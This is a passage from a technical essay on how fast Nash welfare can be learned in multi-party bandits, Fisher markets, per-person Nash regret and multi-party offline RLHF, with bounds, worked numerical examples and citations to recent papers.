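and over T rounds this adds up to a multiple of T^((M−1)/M). The first payment does reveal the good arm. But if the learner switches to that arm as soon as it sees one, it still spends about 63% of the rounds on average without knowing which arm is good. In the formal proof, Zhang and colleagues set the payment probability at a small multiple of K/T, which makes even one payment unlikely.

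With ten parties and a million rounds, T^(9/10) is about 251,000, so average regret is of order 0.25 per round. At the ordinary rate, √T is 1,000 and average regret is of order 0.001. Both figures leave out the factors that depend on K and M, and in the hard instance those factors matter a good deal:

| Arms | Best Nash welfare | Nash welfare of an even spread | Loss per round before the first payment | √(K/T) |
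|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.0316 |

With two arms, the loss is about 13 times √(K/T), far less than the factor of 250 suggested by the exponents. But the gap widens as the number of rounds grows. In a two-arm problem with a trillion rounds and a correspondingly smaller payment probability, the loss is about 0.0045 per round, while √(K/T) is 0.0000014.

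The same problem is trivial under the other welfare functions. A bad choice lowers party 1's expected reward by at most K/T per round, so the average falls by at most K/(MT) and total utilitarian regret is at most K/M. With two arms and ten parties, that bound is 0.2 after a million rounds. The minimum and the product fall by at most K/T per round, so their total regret is at most K, or 2 in this example. The same choices from the same data give large regret only under the geometric mean.

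In the usual hard problem for ordinary bandits, one arm has a mean slightly above 1/2 and the rest have a mean of exactly 1/2. Zhang and colleagues note that giving party 1 these rewards instead would not prove their result, because √T regret is then achievable for Nash welfare too. The slope of the geometric mean is modest at 1/2, so the difficulty has to come from rewards near zero.

With two arms, party 1 receives only two payments in a million rounds under the best policy and one under an even spread. This halving lowers Nash welfare by the same factor as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 would. A planner who thinks such small rewards are unimportant disagrees with the weight they have in Nash welfare. The lower bound can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a planner who accepts the geometric mean as the measure of loss can't guarantee the ordinary rate on every problem. Some conditions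 on the arms and rewards rule out this instance.

### Why regret grows no faster

The upper bound requires more than a Hölder constant. Zhang and colleagues use a UCB algorithm that pulls every arm a few times, with the number growing only as log(KT), and then maximizes Nash welfare under inflated estimates. Their margins differ from those of Hossain and colleagues. If a party's estimated reward from an arm is r after n pulls, the margin is roughly

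√(r/n) + 1/n

with constants and logarithms left out. It is much narrower than 1/√n when r is small. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.0001, for example, it is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. Such margins are valid because a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean.

Jones and colleagues also used margins that depend on the reward, but theirs narrow as rewards approach 1. Precision matters there for the product, which is large only if most of its many factors are close to 1, whereas for the geometric mean it matters near zero.

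As with the product, a round's loss is at most the amount by which the margins inflate the chosen distribution's welfare. Zhang and colleagues choose a small threshold σ and split the rounds into two groups.

In some rounds, at least one party has a true expected reward of σ or less under the chosen distribution. That party's inflated reward is at most about 2σ + 1/n. All other rewards are at most 1, so inflated Nash welfare can't exceed (2σ + 1/n)^(1/M), and neither can the loss. These rounds may include serious errors about the near-zero party, but the inflated welfare is itself small, which limits the damage. Summed over all rounds, this part contributes at most about

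T × σ^(1/M) + K^(1/M) × T^((M−1)/M)

In the remaining rounds every party's expected reward is above σ. The M-th root of a reward r has a slope proportional to r^(1/M − 1). Multiplying by a margin of √(r/n) gives

r^(1/M − 1/2) / √n

For more than two parties, the exponent of r is negative, so the error is largest when r is close to σ. Over all rounds, this part contributes about σ^(1/M − 1/2) × K√T.

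A larger σ increases the first contribution and reduces the second. The two balance at σ = K²/T, which gives the regret bound K^(2/M) × T^((M−1)/M). With two arms and a million rounds, the threshold σ is 0.000004.

For two parties, the exponent 1/M − 1/2 is zero, the same cancellation as in estimating two-party welfare, and regret grows as √T. With three parties, regret grows as T^(2/3), so M = 3 is the smallest number of parties for which regret in this bandit grows faster than √T.

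### How much of the gap is scale

Part of the difference between the √T regret for the product and the T^((M−1)/M) regret for the geometric mean comes from measuring regret in different units, since the same policy maximizes both objectives when mean rewards are fixed.

Suppose the best a learner can do for ten parties is to give each an expected reward of 0.5, for a product of just under 0.001. If it instead leaves some party with an expected reward of zero in every round, its product regret is just under 0.001 per round. After a million rounds, a regret bound of √T allows an average of 0.001 per round, even with a constant of 1 and no factors for K or M, so the learner would satisfy the bound without having learned anything. Measured by the geometric mean, its regret would be 0.5 per round.

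The proof by Jones and colleagues explicitly uses this scale. They set aside rounds in which many parties fall noticeably short of 1, because the product is then too small for any mistake to matter. With T = 1,000,000, their condition covers a round in which 332 parties each have an inflated expected reward of 0.875. The product of those rewards is below 10⁻¹⁸, although their geometric mean is 0.875. A policy that serves hundreds of parties fairly well can therefore count as worthless under the product. This also helps explain how the leading term of their second bound can be independent of M, since adding parties who receive less than 1 shrinks the product used to measure the learner's loss.

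A regret guarantee for the product implies only a weak one for the geometric mean. For non-negative numbers with a at least b, a^(1/M) − b^(1/M) is at most (a − b)^(1/M), so average product regret of 1/√T implies average Nash regret of at most T^(−1/(2M)). With ten parties and a million rounds, this bound is 0.50, while Zhang and colleagues' rate gives 0.25. They lower the exponent of T in the bound on total regret from 1 − 1/(2M) to 1 − 1/M and prove that no lower exponent is possible in general.

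Scale doesn't explain the difference between Nash and utilitarian welfare, however. Doubling every reward doubles both the geometric mean and the average, and both lie between 0 and 1, so their regrets are directly comparable. For three or more parties, the geometric mean has a slower worst-case rate than the average, for the reason shown in the hard instance. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which studies parties with multidimensional rewards and limited communication, still defines Nash welfare as the product.

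### M or 2M in the exponent

An average regret of T^(−1/M) reaches ε after about 1/ε^M rounds. As with estimating welfare from samples, the exponent M depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1. If the noise instead stays constant near zero, the exponent rises to 2M, as in the general Hölder bound.

Suppose a learner has to tell a mean reward of 0.0001 from zero. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a single 1 proves the mean is above zero, and the first 1 appears after about 10,000 pulls on average. If each observation has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner needs 25 million pulls to reduce the standard error to 0.0001.

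With constant noise, the margin has to be about 1/√n for every reward, however small. Zhang and colleagues work out the regret of their method with margins this wide. In rounds without a near-zero party, the loss becomes r^(1/M − 1)/√n, the balance shifts to σ = √(K/T), and regret grows as T^((2M−1)/(2M)). The general Hölder bound and the conversion from product regret give the same rate.

A small change to the hard instance suggests that a better algorithm could not avoid this rate when the noise really is constant. In the changed instance, the good arm gives party 1 a mean reward of √(K/T), the other arms stay at zero, and every observation has noise with standard deviation 1. After T/K pulls of each arm, the standard error is also √(K/T), so the learner still cannot reliably identify the good arm. Its loss per round is a multiple of (K/T)^(1/(2M)).

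Leaving out constants and the number of arms, the two noise assumptions give the following figures:

| Parties | Average regret at T = 1,000,000, rewards in [0, 1] | Same, constant noise | Rounds for average regret of 0.1, rewards in [0, 1] | Same, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.251 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
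| 10 | 0.251 | 0.501 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The average needs about 100 rounds in every row under either assumption.

### Rewards that change from round to round

So far each arm has had fixed mean rewards. In the adversarial version, rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Nash welfare is then computed separately for each round, from that round's rewards and the learner's distribution over arms. The learner competes with the best single distribution in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues proved that, even with two parties and two arms, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round may never shrink.

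In their construction party 2 always receives 1, and party 1 receives 0 or 1 from each arm. In every round, chance determines which arms would pay party 1, with probabilities that depend on which of two worlds the learner is in:

| Arms that would pay party 1 | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Only the first | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 |

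In both worlds the first arm succeeds 40% of the time and the second succeeds 50% of the time. The learner sees only the result of the arm it pulls, so however much data it collects, it can't learn how often both arms would have succeeded in the same round, and it can't tell the worlds apart. But the best policy depends on how often the arms succeed together. If the learner pulls the first arm with probability p, Nash welfare is √p when only the first arm succeeds and √(1 − p) when only the second does. The best p is 0.20 in world A and about 0.31 in world B.

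Every choice of p falls short of the best policy by at least 0.0005 per round in one of the worlds, or at least 500 over a million rounds. Zhang and colleagues state a larger per-round loss of 1/500, which does not follow from their probabilities, but the proof needs only a positive constant.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for the product, using a construction in which both parties' rewards vary. The product is Lipschitz, so the geometric mean's steep slope at zero is not what makes the problem impossible. √T regret is achievable for utilitarian welfare because it is linear in the rewards. It depends only on the 40% and 50% payment rates, which the learner can estimate, so standard algorithms for adversarial bandits work. The impossibility also depends on the limited feedback. In bandit convex optimization, a related problem, the learner observes the welfare of the whole distribution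 it chose, and √T regret is possible for concave objectives such as Nash welfare.

The learner can also achieve √T regret if it sees the rewards of all arms after each round. An algorithm from Zhang and colleagues has regret of order √(KT log T) for every welfare function that is concave, lies between 0 and 1, and never falls when a reward rises. The average, the minimum and the geometric mean qualify, and the bound does not depend on the number of parties. The algorithm adds up the slopes of welfare from past rounds and uses the total to score each distribution over arms. It then picks the distribution with the highest score after subtracting a penalty that grows as any arm's probability approaches zero.

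This penalty makes the infinite slope harmless because it keeps changes to a small probability roughly proportional to that probability. The relevant quantity is therefore the slope multiplied by the probability. For √p, the slope is 1/(2√p), so the product is √p/2, which never exceeds 1/2. Concavity guarantees a similar limit for the other welfare functions. A second algorithm, specific to Nash welfare, has regret of order K^(1/2 − 1/M) × √(MT), which is better when arms greatly outnumber parties. If at least one party in each round is indifferent between the arms, regret can be logarithmic in T.

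Seeing every arm does not by itself remove the hard instance, though. These results also measure welfare from the rewards of each round, while the T^((M−1)/M) result uses mean rewards. Suppose the learner sees every arm but the planner still measures welfare from the means. If the good arm rewards party 1 with probability 1/T in each round, the learner never sees that reward in about 37% of runs. It then cannot identify the good arm, and its loss per round is again a multiple of T^(−1/M).

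## Two settings where Nash welfare is learned at the ordinary rate

Nash welfare can be learned at the ordinary rate, for any fixed number of parties, when every party has something substantial to gain and the planner may randomize between options. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare then keeps every party's gain away from zero, where Nash welfare is steep. The hard bandit instance fails the first condition because one party can gain almost nothing from any arm. The ordinary rate also holds when a learner serves people one after another and the same option is best for all of them.

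### Each party's share of its best reward

Suppose the planner can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random, and let π* be the mixed policy with the highest Nash welfare. Take any other policy π, and let the planner follow it with a small probability h and follow π* otherwise. Party i's expected reward changes from Rᵢ(π*) to

Rᵢ(π*) + h × (Rᵢ(π) − Rᵢ(π*))

The logarithm of Nash welfare is the average of the logarithms of the rewards, so at h = 0 it changes at the rate

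(1/M) × [(R₁(π)/R₁(π*) − 1) + … + (R_M(π)/R_M(π*) − 1)]

This rate can't be positive, because π* is already the best policy. Therefore

R₁(π)/R₁(π*) + … + R_M(π)/R_M(π*) ≤ M

No ratio is negative, so none can exceed M. Now let π be the policy that party i likes best, and call its reward there Bᵢ. Then

Rᵢ(π*) ≥ Bᵢ / M

so each of the M parties gets at least 1/M of the most it could get. The divisions are legitimate as long as every Bᵢ is positive. An equal mixture of the parties' favourite policies then gives everyone something, so the best policy must too. If the parties have weights wᵢ, the same steps guarantee party i at least wᵢBᵢ.

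The guarantee can't be improved in general. Suppose four parties receive 1 from option A and 0 from option B, and a fifth party receives 0 from A and 1 from B. If the planner chooses A with probability p, the product of expected rewards is p⁴(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. The fifth party's expected reward is then exactly 0.2.

Divisible goods follow the same rule, with fractions of a good in place of probabilities. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof for this case and an example with two children. Alice values a pack of chocolates at 100 and a pack of gummy bears at 15, while Bob values them at 1 and 10. With two packs of each, giving everything to Alice produces the highest total value, but Nash welfare is highest when Alice gets the chocolates and Bob the gummy bears. Alice then has 200 of a possible 230 and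 Bob 20 of a possible 22, both well above the guaranteed half.

### How reward error passes through

The plug-in policy has a similar guarantee. Suppose the planner estimates each option's reward for each party, keeps the estimates between 0 and 1, and averages them using the policy's probabilities. The argument above then applies to the estimated rewards, so the plug-in policy gives each party at least 1/M of its highest estimated reward. If every party could truly get at least b and no estimate is off by more than η, each party's true reward under the plug-in policy is at least

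(b − η)/M − η

One subtraction of η allows for an underestimate of the party's best reward, and the other allows for an overestimate of its reward under the chosen policy.

The plug-in inequality depends only on the welfare errors at the best policy and the chosen one. Neither leaves any party near zero, so errors at policies that do leave a party there don't affect the bound. At the remaining policies, the slopes of Nash welfare in the M rewards add up to at most 1 divided by the smallest reward, which is about M/b when η is small. The number of observations needed per reward therefore grows at most as M²/(b²ε²), ignoring logarithms, where ε is the permitted loss. This is the ordinary rate, and it holds even when the noise doesn't shrink as rewards approach zero, because no relevant reward is near zero.

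Suppose there are five parties whose best rewards are all 1, and estimates are accurate to 0.01. The best policy gives everyone at least 0.2. Under the plug-in policy, every estimated reward is at least 0.99/5 = 0.198, so every true reward is at least 0.188. The crude limit on the total slope is 1/0.188, about 5.3, which allows a loss of up to 0.11. The slope cannot get that high, because Nash welfare would have to be close to 1 while every party's reward was only 0.188. For rewards between 0.188 and 1, the total slope is at most 1.4, reached when two parties are at 0.188 and three are at 1. The error in each policy's estimated welfare is therefore at most 0.014, so the loss is at most 0.028.

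The corresponding limit on the loss is 0.02 for the average, while the general Hölder bound for Nash welfare would give 0.80. In this setting, an accuracy of 0.03 is enough to keep the loss below 0.1.

### Where the argument fails

The argument fails if the planner must choose a single policy. In the first section, an overestimate of 0.01 led the planner to choose a lopsided policy (0.90, 0.01) over an equal one (0.12, 0.12), which lowered Nash welfare by 0.025. If the planner can mix the two, the best mixture uses the lopsided policy 47% of the time and has a Nash welfare of 0.182. With the same overestimate, the planner would use it 52% of the time and lose only 0.0007. When mixing is allowed, a small error changes the probabilities slightly instead of switching the planner from one policy to the other.

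Without mixing, there may be no policy that satisfies the inequality on the sum of ratios. Researchers call a policy proportionally fair if it satisfies this inequality against every alternative. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) proves that such a policy always maximizes the product of rewards, but notes that a policy that maximizes the product need not be proportionally fair. For example, if the only options give two parties (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1), both maximize Nash welfare, but each leaves one party with a thousandth of what it could have had.

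Mixing also protects only expected rewards. In the example with five parties, the fifth gets nothing 80% of the time. This averages out for a recommender system that makes thousands of choices, but not for a single decision about where to build a clinic.

The guarantee is weak for a party with almost nothing to gain, because 1/M of a tiny best reward is even smaller. In the hard bandit instance, party 1's best reward is K/T, so its guaranteed share is K/(MT). Scaling each party's rewards so that its best reward is 1 doesn't help, because although the Nash-optimal policy stays the same, the estimation errors are scaled too. If a party's best reward is 0.001 and its estimates are off by 0.01, scaling turns the error into 10.

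### Inference in a Fisher market

In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods, and prices adjust until demand equals supply. Each buyer spends its budget on the goods that give it the most value for money. If the budgets wᵢ add up to 1 and buyer i ends up with goods worth uᵢ to it, the equilibrium maximizes

w₁ log u₁ + … + w_M log u_M

This is the logarithm of budget-weighted Nash welfare. Economists use such markets to divide goods fairly by giving every participant the same budget in an artificial currency.

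Liao, Gao and Kroer (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Fisher Market Equilibrium*, study how accurately the Nash welfare of a long-run market can be estimated from a market with a finite sample of its goods. They draw n goods independently from the long-run supply, and the analyst observes the sampled market's equilibrium prices, allocation and utilities. The buyers know their own values, so the only uncertainty is about which goods are drawn. In a food bank, for example, this would be the month-to-month variation in donations.

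The assumptions are that a buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the parts, that each buyer values the whole long-run supply at 1, and that no good is worth more than v̄ per unit to anyone. Once n is at least 2v̄² log(4M/δ), the log Nash welfare of the sampled market is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within about

v̄ × √(M/n)

of the long-run value, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is the ordinary rate, and the number of buyers enters only through a square root. The weighted version of the share guarantee explains why zero causes no trouble. Buyer i gets at least wᵢ in the long-run market, and in a large enough sample at least about half of that, so the logarithms stay in a range where their slope is bounded. A very small budget still weakens this protection for the buyer's own utility, and the bounds on individual utilities depend on the smallest budget.

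The assumptions set each buyer's total value to 1, so a buyer with little to gain makes v̄ large. If a buyer wants only one good in a thousand, that good must be worth 1,000 to it. With two buyers and δ = 0.05, the condition on n then requires about ten million goods, compared with about 41 when v̄ is 2.

Liao and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem. As the number of goods n grows, the error in log Nash welfare, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the variance of the long-run prices. Prices average 1 in this market, so an analyst can estimate the variance by averaging the squared prices and subtracting 1, without knowing any buyer's values. If half the goods cost 0.5 and half cost 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.5. With 10,000 goods, the 95% confidence interval for log Nash welfare is then the estimate ±0.0098, or about ±1% for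 Nash welfare.

The theorem needs almost no further assumptions for Nash welfare, but it needs extra smoothness conditions for individual utilities. When two buyers are nearly tied for many goods, a small change in prices can move all of those goods from one buyer to the other. This can change each buyer's utility a good deal, but it barely changes Nash welfare because the buyers are nearly tied.

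The sampled market understates long-run Nash welfare on average, whereas plug-in estimates are usually optimistic. Suppose two buyers have equal budgets, and half of all goods appeal only to the first and half only to the second. Long-run Nash welfare is 1. A sample with 55 goods for the first buyer and 45 for the second gives utilities of 1.1 and 0.9, and a Nash welfare of 0.995. Any imbalance in the sample lowers Nash welfare below 1. Adding more goods to the sample never increases the average shortfall.

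In this last example all prices equal 1, so the variance in the central limit theorem is zero and the error shrinks faster than the ordinary rate. Regret can also shrink faster than that rate when goods arrive one at a time. In *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) studied a planner who learns each party's value for a good when it arrives and has to assign it at once, without knowing what will come next. Their greedy rule assigns each good where it most increases the welfare achieved so far. If goods are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret after T goods, relative to the best division in hindsight, is of order M log T / T. The result covers Nash welfare and every other power mean with p below 1, but not the minimum.

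The objective is not Lipschitz here either, but Yang and colleagues show that the greedy rule lifts every party's average reward above a fixed multiple of 1/M after a number of goods that grows as log T, and with high probability keeps it there. Log welfare has bounded curvature away from zero, so the t-th good adds an error of at most about 1/t, and the total error is at most about log T. The constant in their bound depends on the distribution of values and can be large if some party wants very little. Utilitarian welfare is still easier, since giving each good to the party that values it most has no regret.

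This rate depends on seeing the values before deciding and on a stable or partly predictable supply. If the distribution of goods can change arbitrarily and the planner has no past data, average regret may never shrink. Yang and colleagues prove that one past run of the process, with a single sample from each period's distribution, is enough to recover the 1/T rate up to logarithmic factors.

### A geometric mean over people served in turn

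The second setting is a bandit in which each round serves a new person, such as the next patient in a clinical trial. There are K arms, each with one mean reward that is the same for everyone, and μ* is the highest of these means. Let rₜ be the expected reward of person t, calculated before the trial begins, so that it averages over both the outcomes and the learner's choice of arm. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* defines Nash regret after T people as

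μ* − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

Unlike the regret in the previous section, this is already an average per person.

Every person counts as a party here, so there are T parties. Barman, Khan, Maiti and Sawarni, who introduced this measure, gave an algorithm with Nash regret of order √(K log T / T). Average regret can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than √(K/T), so replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean worsens the rate by at most a factor of √(log T). With the exponent for the many-party bandit, learning would be hopeless with a million parties.

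A low reward makes Nash welfare harder to learn only if it is far below the overall level of Nash welfare. In the many-party bandit, party 1's reward stayed close to zero under every policy while everyone else received 1. Here, the same arm is best for everyone. If μ* is tiny, all rewards are tiny, and Nash regret is small because it can't exceed μ*. If μ* is large, the learner can give every person a reasonable expected reward even while exploring.

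The standard upper-confidence algorithm fails to do this. Barman and colleagues consider two arms, one that always pays 1 and one whose mean is (2e)^(−T), where e is about 2.718. The algorithm pulls the bad arm at least log T times while its margin is still wide. It also chooses arms by a fixed rule, so unless the bad arm happens to pay, which is extremely unlikely, the same people receive it every time. Each of them has an expected reward below e^(−T), and together they reduce the geometric mean to at most

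(e^(−T))^(log T / T) = 1/T

Nash regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/T. With 1,000 people, the algorithm gives the bad arm to about a dozen of them, so average welfare is close to 0.99, but Nash welfare is at most 0.001.

The repair is to choose arms uniformly at random during an initial phase. Each person in this phase has a chance of 1/K of getting the best arm, and so an expected reward of at least μ*/K. The learner still tries the bad arm, but nobody is certain to receive it. If the phase lasts for τ people, it multiplies Nash welfare by no less than

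K^(−τ/T)

which is about 1 − τ log K / T. With ten arms, a million people and 10,000 of them in the first phase, this factor is 0.977.

After the first phase, the algorithm picks the arm with the highest Nash confidence bound, which is the arm's average observed reward, μ̂, plus a margin of about √(μ̂ log T / n) after n pulls. The first phase provides enough observations of each arm to rule out arms with means far below μ*, so everyone served afterward has an expected reward near μ*. In that range the geometric mean behaves much like the average, and the usual bandit argument gives the √T rate.

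In the simplest version, the first phase of exploration lasts 16√(KT log T / log K) rounds, or about 124,000 of the million people in the ten-arm example. The constants in the proof are also large, so even with a million people, Nash regret is only guaranteed to be at most about 0.57. An improved version explores only until some arm's total reward passes a threshold, which takes about K log T / μ* rounds, and achieves the √(K log T / T) bound. Both results establish how quickly regret shrinks, but not that it is small in a trial of ordinary size.

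The repair also depends on calculating expected rewards before the learner chooses its arms. Barman and colleagues discuss a stricter measure, which takes the geometric mean of the chosen arms' means in each run and then averages over runs. Under that measure, assigning a single person to an arm with a mean of zero reduces the welfare of the whole run to zero, even if the assignment was random. The guarantee is therefore less useful to a planner who cares about the treatment people actually receive, and not only about their prospects beforehand.

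### Ordinary confidence bounds and other power means

The Nash confidence bound, like the reward-dependent margins in the many-party bandit, is valid only for bounded, nonnegative rewards. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, AISTATS 2026) removes this restriction. Its algorithm explores uniformly for longer, then switches to the ordinary upper confidence bound, whose margin does not depend on the estimated reward.

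Suppose μ* is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier algorithm pulls each arm 1/μ* = 100 times in the first phase. The ordinary margin, 1/√n, is then 0.1, ten times the best mean, so the learner could still choose a worthless arm. The Nash margin is √(0.01/100) = 0.01. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm pulls each arm 1/μ*² = 10,000 times, which reduces the ordinary margin to 0.01 as well. The extra exploration is acceptable because regret never exceeds μ*, so regret is small whenever μ* is too small for the exploration to finish soon enough.

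The resulting Nash regret is of order σ√(K log K log T / T), where σ measures the size of the noise. The noise may be normally distributed and individual rewards may be negative, as long as every arm's mean is at least zero. Noise that stays constant near zero raised the exponent from M to 2M in the many-party bandit, but it doesn't change the rate here. The learner must know σ and T in advance.

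The two-phase approach also works when there are too many arms to try one by one. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, describe each arm by d numbers and assume that its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The learner uses the geometry of the set of arms to find a lottery over at most d + 1 of them with an expected reward of at least μ*/(d + 1), because choosing uniformly among all the arms could give almost everyone a poor one. In each exploration round, the learner tosses a coin to decide between this lottery and an arm chosen to help estimate the weights. Nash regret is then of order d/√T up to logarithmic factors, the same dependence on d and T as the best possible average regret.

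*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* also covers the other power means over people. For p between 0 and 1 the Nash bound carries over directly, because these means are at least as large as the geometric mean. For negative p the bound is of order

max(1, |p|) × K^((|p|+1)/2) × √(log T / T)

with σ left out. The growth in T is still the ordinary one. An earlier analysis, *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024), required every arm to have a mean reward of at least about √K / T^(1/4), which is 0.1 for ten arms and a million people before logarithms. That assumption excludes the example in which the upper-confidence algorithm fails.

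The bounds depend much more strongly on K as p falls. With ten arms, again ignoring constants and logarithms, they reach 0.1 after 1,000 people for Nash welfare, 10,000 for p = −1 and 2.5 billion for p = −5. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that strong fairness may be unattainable in the short run, but they do not prove a matching lower bound for p below −1.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, as the first person's position shows. Suppose one of K arms always pays 1, the others pay nothing, and the learner has no idea which is which. For at least one position of the good arm, the first person's expected reward is at most 1/K. Even if everyone else receives 1, the power mean is then at most

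((K^|p| + T − 1) / T)^(−1/|p|)

With K = 10, p = −5 and 100,000 people, this is 0.87, so the first person alone causes a regret of 0.13. As p goes to minus infinity, welfare becomes the expected reward of the worst-off person, and regret can't fall below 1 − 1/K however many people follow. This reverses the order of difficulty for sampled parties, where the minimum was as easy to optimize as the average and Nash welfare was harder.

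## Offline RLHF with several parties: the 2024 analysis and its reference rewards

In the bandits and markets discussed so far, the planner observes rewards or values directly, sometimes with noise. In RLHF, developers usually see only people's choices between responses. They often work offline, from a fixed set of comparisons, so they can't ask people about responses missing from it.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses this setting for several parties. It first appeared in March 2024 as *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. The paper proves bounds for Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare that all shrink at the ordinary rate. However, the Nash and egalitarian bounds also depend on how well the comparisons cover the response each party likes least, so they need data with broader coverage.

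### Learning rewards from comparisons

The usual model of people's choices, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a party with reward function R prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means picking the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

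If the parties disagree, fitting one reward function to everyone's choices loses information. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population assigns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, each response wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. A planner who knows which party made each comparison can estimate the two reward functions separately.

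The analysis assumes that each party's reward is linear in a feature vector φ(s, a), which describes response a to prompt s with d numbers. Party m has its own vector of d weights, θ_m, and its reward is the inner product θ_m · φ(s, a). In a language model, the features can come from the last hidden layer. The weight vectors have norm at most B, and the feature vectors have norm at most L.

With many parties and few comparisons from each, estimating every θ_m separately would be wasteful. Zhong and colleagues assume that

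θ_m = U α_m

where U is a d × r matrix shared by all parties and α_m is a list of r numbers for party m, with r much smaller than d. The columns of U are common dimensions of taste, such as a liking for brevity, and α_m records how much the party cares about each. With 1,000 parties, d = 1,000 and r = 3, the planner has 6,000 numbers to estimate instead of a million.

The planner fits U and all the α_m together. With n comparisons from each party, the error in a party's weights is of order

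Γ = √((r² + d r² log d / M) / n)

leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level. For one party on its own, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, obtained √(d/n). In the example, sharing reduces the figure above n from 1,000 to about 71, so each party needs about 14 times fewer comparisons. With only 50 parties the figure would be about 1,250, and the bound would be no better than separate estimation.

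Joint estimation also requires that the parties differ enough to reveal all r dimensions of taste, and that the comparisons vary at least somewhat in every direction of the space of descriptions.

### Coverage and pessimism

Γ measures error relative to how much the comparisons vary. A comparison between responses a and b gives information about θ_m only along the difference of their descriptions, x = φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). Let Σ_m be the average of xxᵀ over party m's comparisons. For any direction z, the error in the estimate of z · θ_m is then at most

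‖Σ_m^(−1/2) z‖ × Γ

The first factor is the coverage coefficient of z. If z has length 1 and lies along one of the principal axes of the data, the coefficient is 1/√v, where v is the mean square of the comparisons along z. The coefficient is therefore large when the comparisons vary little along z.

Poor coverage can make the plug-in policy perform badly. Suppose response X has a reward 1 lower than response A's and is compared only once, with A. X wins that comparison in 27% of data sets. When it does, maximum likelihood places X's reward as far above A's as the limits on rewards allow, and the planner may choose X. A million more comparisons among the other responses wouldn't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist in a problem with four responses, where the plug-in policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above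 one.

Their remedy is pessimism, which Zhong and colleagues extend to several parties. Around each party's estimated weights, the planner builds a confidence set that very probably contains the true weights. The planner then scores each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those sets and chooses the policy with the highest score. For one party, the score is the estimated reward minus the coverage coefficient times the radius of the confidence set.

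Write V(π) for this pessimistic score and W(π) for true welfare. The loss from choosing π̂ instead of the best policy π* is

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − V(π*)] + [V(π*) − V(π̂)] + [V(π̂) − W(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest score. If the confidence sets contain the true weights, the score is a lower bound on welfare, so the last bracket can't be positive either. The loss is therefore at most W(π*) − V(π*), the error at the best policy alone. With pessimism, the planner no longer needs accurate welfare estimates for every policy it might choose by mistake, as the plug-in inequality in the first section required.

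### The missing zero

Adding 10 to all of a party's rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't change the probability of any choice. Therefore, no amount of comparison data can identify the zero point of a party's rewards. A linear model without a constant term assigns a level to each reward, but only by convention.

A utilitarian planner can ignore this gap. Adding a constant c to one party's rewards raises the average by c/M under every policy, and the ranking stays the same. Nash and egalitarian planners can't ignore it. The table below takes the example with responses A, B and C and adds 1 to all of the first party's rewards, which become 2, 1.5 and 1:

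| Response | Average | Nash | Minimum | Average after shift | Nash after shift | Minimum after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian planner rates the three responses equally before and after the shift. Nash and egalitarian planners switch from B to C, the response the first party likes least, because the shift makes that party look well off whichever response is chosen.

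Rescaling one party's rewards affects the objectives differently. Multiplying the first party's original rewards by 3 changes the averages to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the utilitarian choice becomes A. Nash welfare rises by the same factor under every policy, so its ranking can't change. An egalitarian planner, who maximizes the minimum reward, prefers rewards of (4, 3) to (2, 4), but doubling the first party's rewards turns these into (8, 3) and (4, 4), and the planner then prefers (4, 4).

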